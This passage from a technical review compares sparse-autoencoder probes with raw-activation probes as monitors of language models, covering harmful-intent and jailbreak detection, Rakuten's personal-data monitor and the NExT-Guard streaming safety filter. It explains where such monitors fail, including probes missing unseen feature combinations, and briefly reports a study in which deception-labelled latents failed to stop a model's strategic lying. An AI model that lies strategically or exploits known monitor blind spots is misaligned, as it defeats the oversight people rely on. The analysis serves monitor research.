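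Bricken and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, and gave its output to the SAE probe as an additional input. This closed the gap in cases where latents had done worse than raw activations. Oddly, the error alone was about as informative as the latents or the raw activations.

They suggest this may be because their SAE shrinks its latents. If a latent should be 2.0 but comes out as 1.7, the error still contains 0.3 times that latent's vector, which a probe can detect. A probe can therefore read a concept from the error even when the SAE has a latent for it.

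The loss can be very small. In the matched columns of the deception table, probes on latents came within 0.03 of probes on raw activations when the training data was suitable. Lost information is a good explanation for part of the gap in DeepMind's test, but using an SAE doesn't always lose much information.

### A missing concept, or one in pieces

DeepMind's SAEs apparently had no single latent for harmful intent, since a probe on one latent couldn't fit the training data but a probe on about 20 could. The signs of harmful intent may be spread over latents for subjects such as poison, malware and fraud. If so, a probe on a few of them would learn the subjects in its training prompts and miss harmful requests about others.

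That would explain why small SAE probes generalise poorly, but not why probes on the reconstruction also did worse. The reconstruction combines all the latents, so a linear probe on it can recombine evidence split across them. At least some of the evidence must therefore have been missing or distorted.

SAEs can miss many features even when they reconstruct their inputs fairly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on synthetic data where the true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

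A latent's label can also be misleading. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that latents automatically labelled as related to deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. Either the labels were wrong or the lying depended on many features together. In a separate insider-trading test, plots of the SAE activations showed some clear differences between the model's responses. These differences suggest that the latents contained useful information under other labels.

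Researchers disagree about how much DeepMind's result reveals about SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in reply to the post that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better. He saw the experiment as a test of the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that hypothesis may be false. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, answered that he would have been happy with a slightly worse SAE probe, but that a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts.

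Marks thinks a fairer test is to have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which to keep or remove. In a small example of this, Bricken and colleagues removed a latent for academic formatting, which was a shortcut, and retrained the probe. Its performance fell on several synthetic sets and didn't clearly change on the "human" set, the most realistic data available.

### SAEs that have never seen a chat

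The public SAEs for the chat version of Gemma were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs lacked features specific to conversations, so they trained new ones on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones. Each approach closed about half of the gap to the raw probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

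Bricken and colleagues found that extra training data on biology, their target subject, improved the SAE probe on every test set except the "human" one. They also found that performance suffers unless the data for the language model, the SAE and the probe either all mark the user's and assistant's turns or all leave them unmarked. Tillman and Mossing fine-tuned their SAE on 7.7 billion tokens of chat but used no data specific to their classification tasks.

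Training data therefore affect the results but don't fully explain them. DeepMind's SAE probes still did worse than probes on raw activations after the SAEs were trained on chat data. Moustafa and colleagues' SAE probes nearly matched probes on raw activations, even though their SAE came from the pretrained model, before any chat training.

### Familiar features in new combinations

A new jailbreak may combine familiar elements in ways not seen in training. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied why both linear probes and SAEs can fail on such combinations.

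The earlier example of three features in a two-entry activation shows the problem for a linear probe. The features have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and strengths from 0 to 1. Suppose the monitor should flag any text in which feature 1, a harmful request, is stronger than 0.5. In the training data, features 1 and 2 occur together, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never do.

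A probe with weights (1, 0.58) computes the strength of feature 1 minus the strength of feature 3. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every training example correctly. If features 1 and 3 later occur together with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.1 and the probe misses the request. If all strengths are equally likely, it misses three quarters of the harmful texts in which both features occur.

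An algorithm can avoid the mistake if it is given the three directions and limited to at most two features, because only features 1 and 3 can add up to that activation. FISTA, a standard algorithm for such problems, searches for each activation's latents separately. It repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them towards zero so that few stay active. An SAE's encoder instead estimates all the latents in one pass.

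In synthetic tests with 50 to 10,000 features, FISTA was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations if it knew the true directions. When the researchers kept the directions an SAE had learned and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, there was no consistent gain in accuracy. The main problem was therefore that the SAE had learned the wrong directions, although the paper's introduction argues that its quick encoder is at fault. With 5,000 features, only about 3% of the latents that a TopK SAE activated corresponded to features that were present.

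Their repair, DL-FISTA, learns new directions by alternating between FISTA and updates to the directions. With up to 500 synthetic features, it reached 92% accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind with many more features. The researchers also tried it on real activations, using eight text-classification datasets:

| Model | Raw activations | SAE latents | DL-FISTA |
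|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |

The repair closed the one-point gap on Gemma and beat the raw probe by 0.17 points on both models. On Pythia, that margin is about 14 of 8,000 test texts. A published correction to the Gemma results changed only their presentation, for example by replacing standard deviations with standard errors.

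These are modest gains on easy tasks, such as recognising a news topic or a programming language, and the test texts resemble the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of concepts in natural text, so the advantage on unseen combinations has been shown only on synthetic data.

DL-FISTA would also require a lot of computation in a monitor. It ran for 200 iterations on each Gemma activation. With 16,384 latents and 2,304 activation entries, that takes about 15 billion multiplications, several times as many as the model itself needs for a token.

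### When one direction dominates the activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different fault in SAE training. In many models, a few activation entries become extremely large at certain tokens, often the first in the text. The first principal component then accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance. Because an SAE is trained to minimise squared error, training strongly favours reconstructing this component accurately, even if the SAE reconstructs everything else less accurately.

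The usual quality score, the share of total variance explained, does not reflect the damage. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. They also used different latents to reconstruct the first component in each training run. In five of the most affected models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match in another run.

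Delisle and Tan's repair subtracts the first component before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recur in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by 34% in Qwen and by at most 5% in the other models.

The repair had much less effect on probes. Delisle and Tan tested them on two sets of reviews, news topics and emotions, averaging each latent over up to 64 tokens. The table gives mean accuracy for five of their eight models, with the standard SAE before the slash and the repaired one after it.

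| Model | Raw activations | 20 latents | 100 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 75.1% / 74.8% | 79.0% / 79.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9% | 78.8% / 79.7% | 82.6% / 83.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2% | 78.9% / 79.3% | 82.0% / 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% / 79.3% | 83.3% / 82.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4% | 79.8% / 80.1% | 83.9% / 83.9% |

The repair changed accuracy by less than one point in every model. Using 100 latents instead of 20 recovered far more of the gap, which fits the idea that the relevant evidence is spread over many latents. The first component hardly matters for these tasks. Removing it from the raw activations changed the raw probes' accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and a probe on that component alone was barely better than guessing.

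This fault is also unlikely to explain DeepMind's result on harmful intent. In Gemma-2-9B, the first component accounts for less of the variance than in any other model Delisle and Tan tested, and 92% of the top latents recurred across training runs even without the repair.

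## Rakuten: a case where sparse autoencoder probes won

Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, uses a probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. It deployed this design after SAE probes clearly outperformed raw-activation probes on real messages, as reported in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025). This result differs from the comparison on 113 datasets and from the harmful-intent test in which Smith and colleagues found linear probes on raw activations more reliable.

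Goodfire sells interpretability tools, including the platform the two companies used to build the monitor, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the production messages are private.

### A label for every token

The monitor looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages, so that Rakuten can remove them before the messages reach outside model providers. Rakuten has to know which words to delete, so the probe labels each token as one of these four kinds of personal data or as "none", and needs no pooling.

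Goodfire and Rakuten couldn't train on customers' personal data, so they used messages written by a language model. The monitor works as follows:

1. Split the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens, with an overlap of 32 tokens.
2. Run Llama 3.1 8B on each chunk and take every token's activation at layer 12. This "sidecar" model runs alongside the main model that answers the user.
3. Pass each activation of 4,096 numbers through the SAE's encoder, which turns it into 32,768 latents.
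4. Use a classifier on the latents to choose a class for each token.

Because of the overlap, any name or address of up to 32 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. Goodfire keeps the chunks short because activations grow with context length, which can cause probe errors. But the probe can't use anything outside the chunk, such as a question earlier in a long message that would explain a string of digits.

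A sidecar takes much more compute than a probe on the main model's own activations. Even if Llama stops after 12 of its 32 layers, it needs about 2.6 billion multiplications per token. The SAE encoder adds 134 million, or about 5%. Goodfire still found the system 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, two prompted models with comparable performance. A raw-activation probe on the same sidecar would save about as much.

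### Ahead of the other probes, but not of DeBERTa

Goodfire published the recall and F1 scores of the competing methods as charts. Recall is another name for the detection rate. The written results rank the methods on real messages:

| Method | Input | Classifier | Result on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | Latents | Random forest | Best of the probes |
| Raw-activation probe | Activations | XGBoost, with a random forest for comparison | Much less robust than the SAE probe |
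| Attention probes | Activations or latents | Attention | More robust than the raw-activation probe, but behind the SAE probe |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Text | The model itself, with a linear output layer | Equal to the SAE probe on exact matches, better on partial ones |

An exact match requires the predicted tokens to cover the whole name or address and nothing else. A partial match requires the method to mark at least half of the tokens in the name or address as personal data of any kind. A probe that marks five tokens of a ten-token address gets credit for a partial match, although half of the address gets through. If it marks all ten and the comma after them, it fails the exact match, although none of the address gets through. Rakuten needs to know the share of sensitive tokens that get through, which neither measure quite captures.

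Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model than Llama 3.1 8B, on the same task with synthetic data. Its success shows that a detector can transfer from synthetic messages to real ones without SAE features. DeBERTa may have an advantage at the start of an address because it reads text in both directions. When Llama processes the "12" in "12 Elm Street", it hasn't yet seen the street name, so the activation contains little evidence that the number is part of an address.

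The only pair of F1 scores in the text is 96% for the SAE probe and 51% for Llama 3.1 8B prompted to do the same job. This is good evidence for training a probe instead of prompting a small model, but it isn't evidence for SAEs, because a raw-activation probe would also have learned from labelled examples. An F1 score of 96% could mean a recall anywhere from about 92% to 100%. At the lower end, the monitor would miss one item in 13, which matters when the main aim is avoiding leaks.

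Goodfire is less cautious in its marketing than in its research. Its customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, advertises "best-in-class recall" and doesn't mention DeBERTa. In the research post, Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues for probes on the grounds that a company already running a sidecar can add one for another kind of content with almost no overhead and without affecting the existing probes. This argument is sensible, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations.

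### Decision trees suit latents

The SAE probe and the main raw-activation probe used different classifiers because Goodfire chose the best-performing one for each kind of input. Both classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on a single input number, such as whether entry 7 is above 0.4. A random forest averages the predictions of its trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

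Suppose an activation has two entries, and a token belongs to a phone number whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. Logistic regression can represent this rule with two equal weights. Each split in a decision tree tests only x₁ or x₂, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, and it needs more examples for every step. The staircase is much harder to learn when the activation has thousands of entries. If the SAE has a latent that becomes active when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the tree needs only one split, on that latent.

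Goodfire also reported a random forest probe on raw activations, so the SAE probe's lead isn't just a difference between random forests and XGBoost. But the comparison would still be unfair if random forests suit SAE latents better than raw activations. Goodfire found that XGBoost worked better than logistic regression on raw activations, which is evidence against this explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on the tuning, which Goodfire doesn't describe. Poor tuning can badly weaken a linear probe, as it did in the Gemini team's tests on open datasets.

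The attention probes are further evidence that the classifier matters. One of them used the same SAE latents as the random forest but did worse on real messages, so using SAE latents wasn't enough to make a probe robust. Goodfire tried many settings for the attention probes and suspects that they suit whole-text tasks better. It also gave rare classes extra weight when training the attention probes, but not when training the other probes.

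A better experiment would train logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on both raw activations and SAE latents, with the same tuning effort and class weights for all six combinations. Adding latents from an SAE with random encoder weights would show whether the SAE's training matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs of this kind, in which training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In its tests of sparse probing on real activations, SAEs with randomly constrained parts scored about 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. If a random forest on these random latents matched Rakuten's SAE probe, the benefit would come from giving the trees thousands of features that are convenient to split on, not from concepts the SAE had learned.

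### Shift, width, token labels or Japanese?

Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests several reasons for it. The first is that the shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Real messages vary more in format and length and contain a different mix of personal data. A change in the mix can make a probe's threshold unsuitable. To check whether this happened, Rakuten could use a small sample of real messages to set every probe's threshold to the same false positive rate, then compare recall on the rest. If the raw-activation probe caught up, its problem would be calibration, and resetting its threshold would be a much simpler fix than using an SAE.

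The second suggestion is that Goodfire's SAE is relatively narrow, with eight latents per activation entry, while most earlier work used about 32. A wide SAE may split one concept over several latents, and a small training set may reveal only some of them. This doesn't fit the other evidence well. The narrowest SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used had fewer than five latents per entry and still brought no advantage. In Goodfire's Japanese-only test, the SAE had 32 latents per entry, and its probe still beat the raw-activation probe. That test also used the chat version of Llama and a slightly different kind of SAE, so isolating the effect of width would require training SAEs of several widths on the same text.

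A more interesting possibility is that token-level labels favoured the SAE probe. In the favourable results from Anthropic and OpenAI, much of the SAE's advantage came from taking each latent's maximum over the text. Rakuten's probe doesn't pool, so its advantage must have another source. A simple test would be to label whole messages by whether they contain any personal data, retrain the probes, and check whether the SAE probe still leads.

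On test data resembling the training data, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on Japanese and mixed-language messages, but not on English alone. Goodfire trained the main SAE on English and Japanese web text, although Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese. The SAE may have used this unlabelled text to learn useful Japanese features that a raw-activation probe couldn't find with its limited labelled data. This explanation would also fit the "living room" latent's failure on French text.

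However, Goodfire used a different SAE for each language setting, at different layers and widths. A more informative test would be to score the real English and Japanese messages separately with the SAE that Rakuten deployed, then repeat this with an SAE trained without Japanese. If Japanese coverage explains the SAE probe's lead, the lead should appear only on Japanese messages and disappear with the second SAE.

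Four months later, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, gave another reason in a Latent Space podcast interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She said the SAE probes had worked well for Rakuten largely because the data were noisy. Although Goodfire has an interest in SAEs, she said that SAE probes had not done better when the company had good datasets, and that in many cases raw-activation probes had been better at detecting things such as hallucinations and harmful intent.

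Goodfire tested label noise by randomly changing between 1% and 50% of the training labels. SAE probes generally did better than raw-activation probes, even on English. But the changes only replaced one kind of personal data label with another, such as a name with an address. Human annotators also miss names entirely, which teaches a probe to miss them too. Nearly all of these tests used random forests for both kinds of input, so the advantage could again come from the classifier. Repeating them with tuned logistic regression and realistic omissions would show whether the advantage depends on the classifier or the kind of label error.

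### Toxic messages in five languages

A study with public models and data also reports an advantage for SAE features. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, classified toxic messages, jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and other texts using three Gemma 2 models and the public Gemma Scope SAEs. They built their classifier in three steps:

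1. Add up each latent's values over all the tokens in the text.
2. Replace the total with 1 if it is greater than 1, and with 0 otherwise.
3. Train a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on all the resulting ones and zeros.

A latent with values of 0.7 and 0.6 on two tokens counts as present because its total, 1.3, passes the threshold, while one with a single value of 0.9 does not. A latent's total is more likely to pass the threshold in a longer text, so the features can also reflect text length.

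Gallifant and colleagues compared this classifier with one based on word frequencies and with a logistic regression on the last token's raw activation. The SAE classifier did best on most tasks. The main comparison used the raw-activation baseline's best result on each task, which favored that baseline. But, as in OpenAI's comparison, the SAE classifier had information from every token, while the baseline used only the last one. A logistic regression on averaged activations or an attention probe would have been a fairer baseline.

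The linear baseline also needed better tuning. The paper specifies an L2 penalty and five-fold cross-validation but reports no search over penalty strengths. The SAE features are binary, while raw activations can be on a very different scale, so the two inputs may need different penalty strengths.

The multilingual results for SAE features and raw activations are much closer than the paper's conclusion suggests. The messages were in English, Spanish, Russian, German and Chinese. The table gives macro F1 scores, which average the F1 of the toxic and non-toxic classes, with SAE features before each slash and raw activations after it.

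| Version of Gemma 2 9B and text | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original languages | 0.759 / 0.772 | 0.794 / 0.792 | 0.766 / 0.765 |
| Base, translated into English | 0.763 / 0.771 | 0.798 / 0.794 | 0.771 / 0.766 |
| Chat, original languages | 0.754 / 0.755 | 0.784 / 0.770 | 0.751 / 0.755 |
| Chat, translated into English | 0.761 / 0.761 | 0.778 / 0.776 | 0.753 / 0.747 |

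SAE features win seven of the 12 comparisons, but their average lead is less than 0.001. In a separate experiment with different amounts of training data, Gallifant and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for SAE features and 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the experiment, even within one study and against a last-token baseline.

Classifiers trained on English and tested on another language also had F1 scores 15 to 20% lower than classifiers trained on the target language. The published overlaps imply that English and each other language shared only about two to eight of their 20 most important latents. A developer who expects messages in several languages should therefore label some examples in each, even when using an SAE.

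The classifiers did worse as the SAEs got wider, which supports Goodfire's preference for narrow SAEs. The results also support using a small sidecar, since latents from the 2B model predicted whether the 9B chat model would answer a factual question correctly almost as well as the 9B model's own latents did. Neither result shows that latents are better than well-pooled raw activations from the same model.

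Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a comparison that would help settle the matter, in which the pooling, feature selection and classifier capacity vary while the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning effort stay fixed. Gallifant and colleagues' data are public, so other researchers could run it.

### Token-level monitoring in 2026

Rakuten's probe was still screening all user queries to its agents in February 2026, according to Deng. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison behind it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *NExT-Guard*, a newer system that also uses latents to judge individual tokens. They wanted to stop harmful text while a model is still writing it, without paying people to label every token.

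They took activations from Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a safety classifier that normally judges complete texts, and passed them through an SAE. Using texts labelled only as safe or unsafe, they took each latent's maximum over the text and calculated

s_j = (average on unsafe texts − average on safe texts) / (standard deviation on unsafe texts + standard deviation on safe texts)

Fang and colleagues kept the roughly 32 latents with the highest s_j. While the model writes, the monitor multiplies each selected latent's current value by its s_j, adds the results, and stops the answer if the sum crosses a threshold. They call the method training-free because it needs no gradient descent, but it still learns its weights from labelled texts.

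The system had an average F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming competitor. The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where the system scored 88.8 and the competitor 63.7. The system trailed by 3.4 points on BeaverTails and led by 0.2 on Aegis 2.0. No other classifier scored above 64 on SafeRLHF, so SafeRLHF's labels may follow an unusual standard that the system learned from its calibration texts. On three sets of prompts, the system averaged 90.8, compared with 84.4 for the best streaming competitor, and led on all three.

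Fang and colleagues also asked annotators to mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Their system usually raised the alarm near that token, while the streaming version of Qwen3Guard tended to raise it before anything unsafe had appeared. This makes Qwen3Guard's alarms after 3% of an answer in Guan and colleagues' test look less impressive, because they may have come before there was anything unsafe to detect.

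The main comparison doesn't include a probe on Qwen3Guard's raw activations. The results therefore show that a safety classifier's activations contain good token-level evidence, but not that an SAE is needed to read it. A linear probe could be trained on the same labelled texts, using the smoothing and weighting that Anthropic developed for whole-exchange labels.

Researchers no longer need Rakuten's messages to make the missing comparison for personal data. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model built to detect such data, and its model card includes tests on the PII-Masking-300k dataset. Researchers could use that dataset to compare SAE latents, raw activations and a dedicated model with the same token labels. Rakuten's real messages would still be the better test of how well each method works on data unlike its training set.
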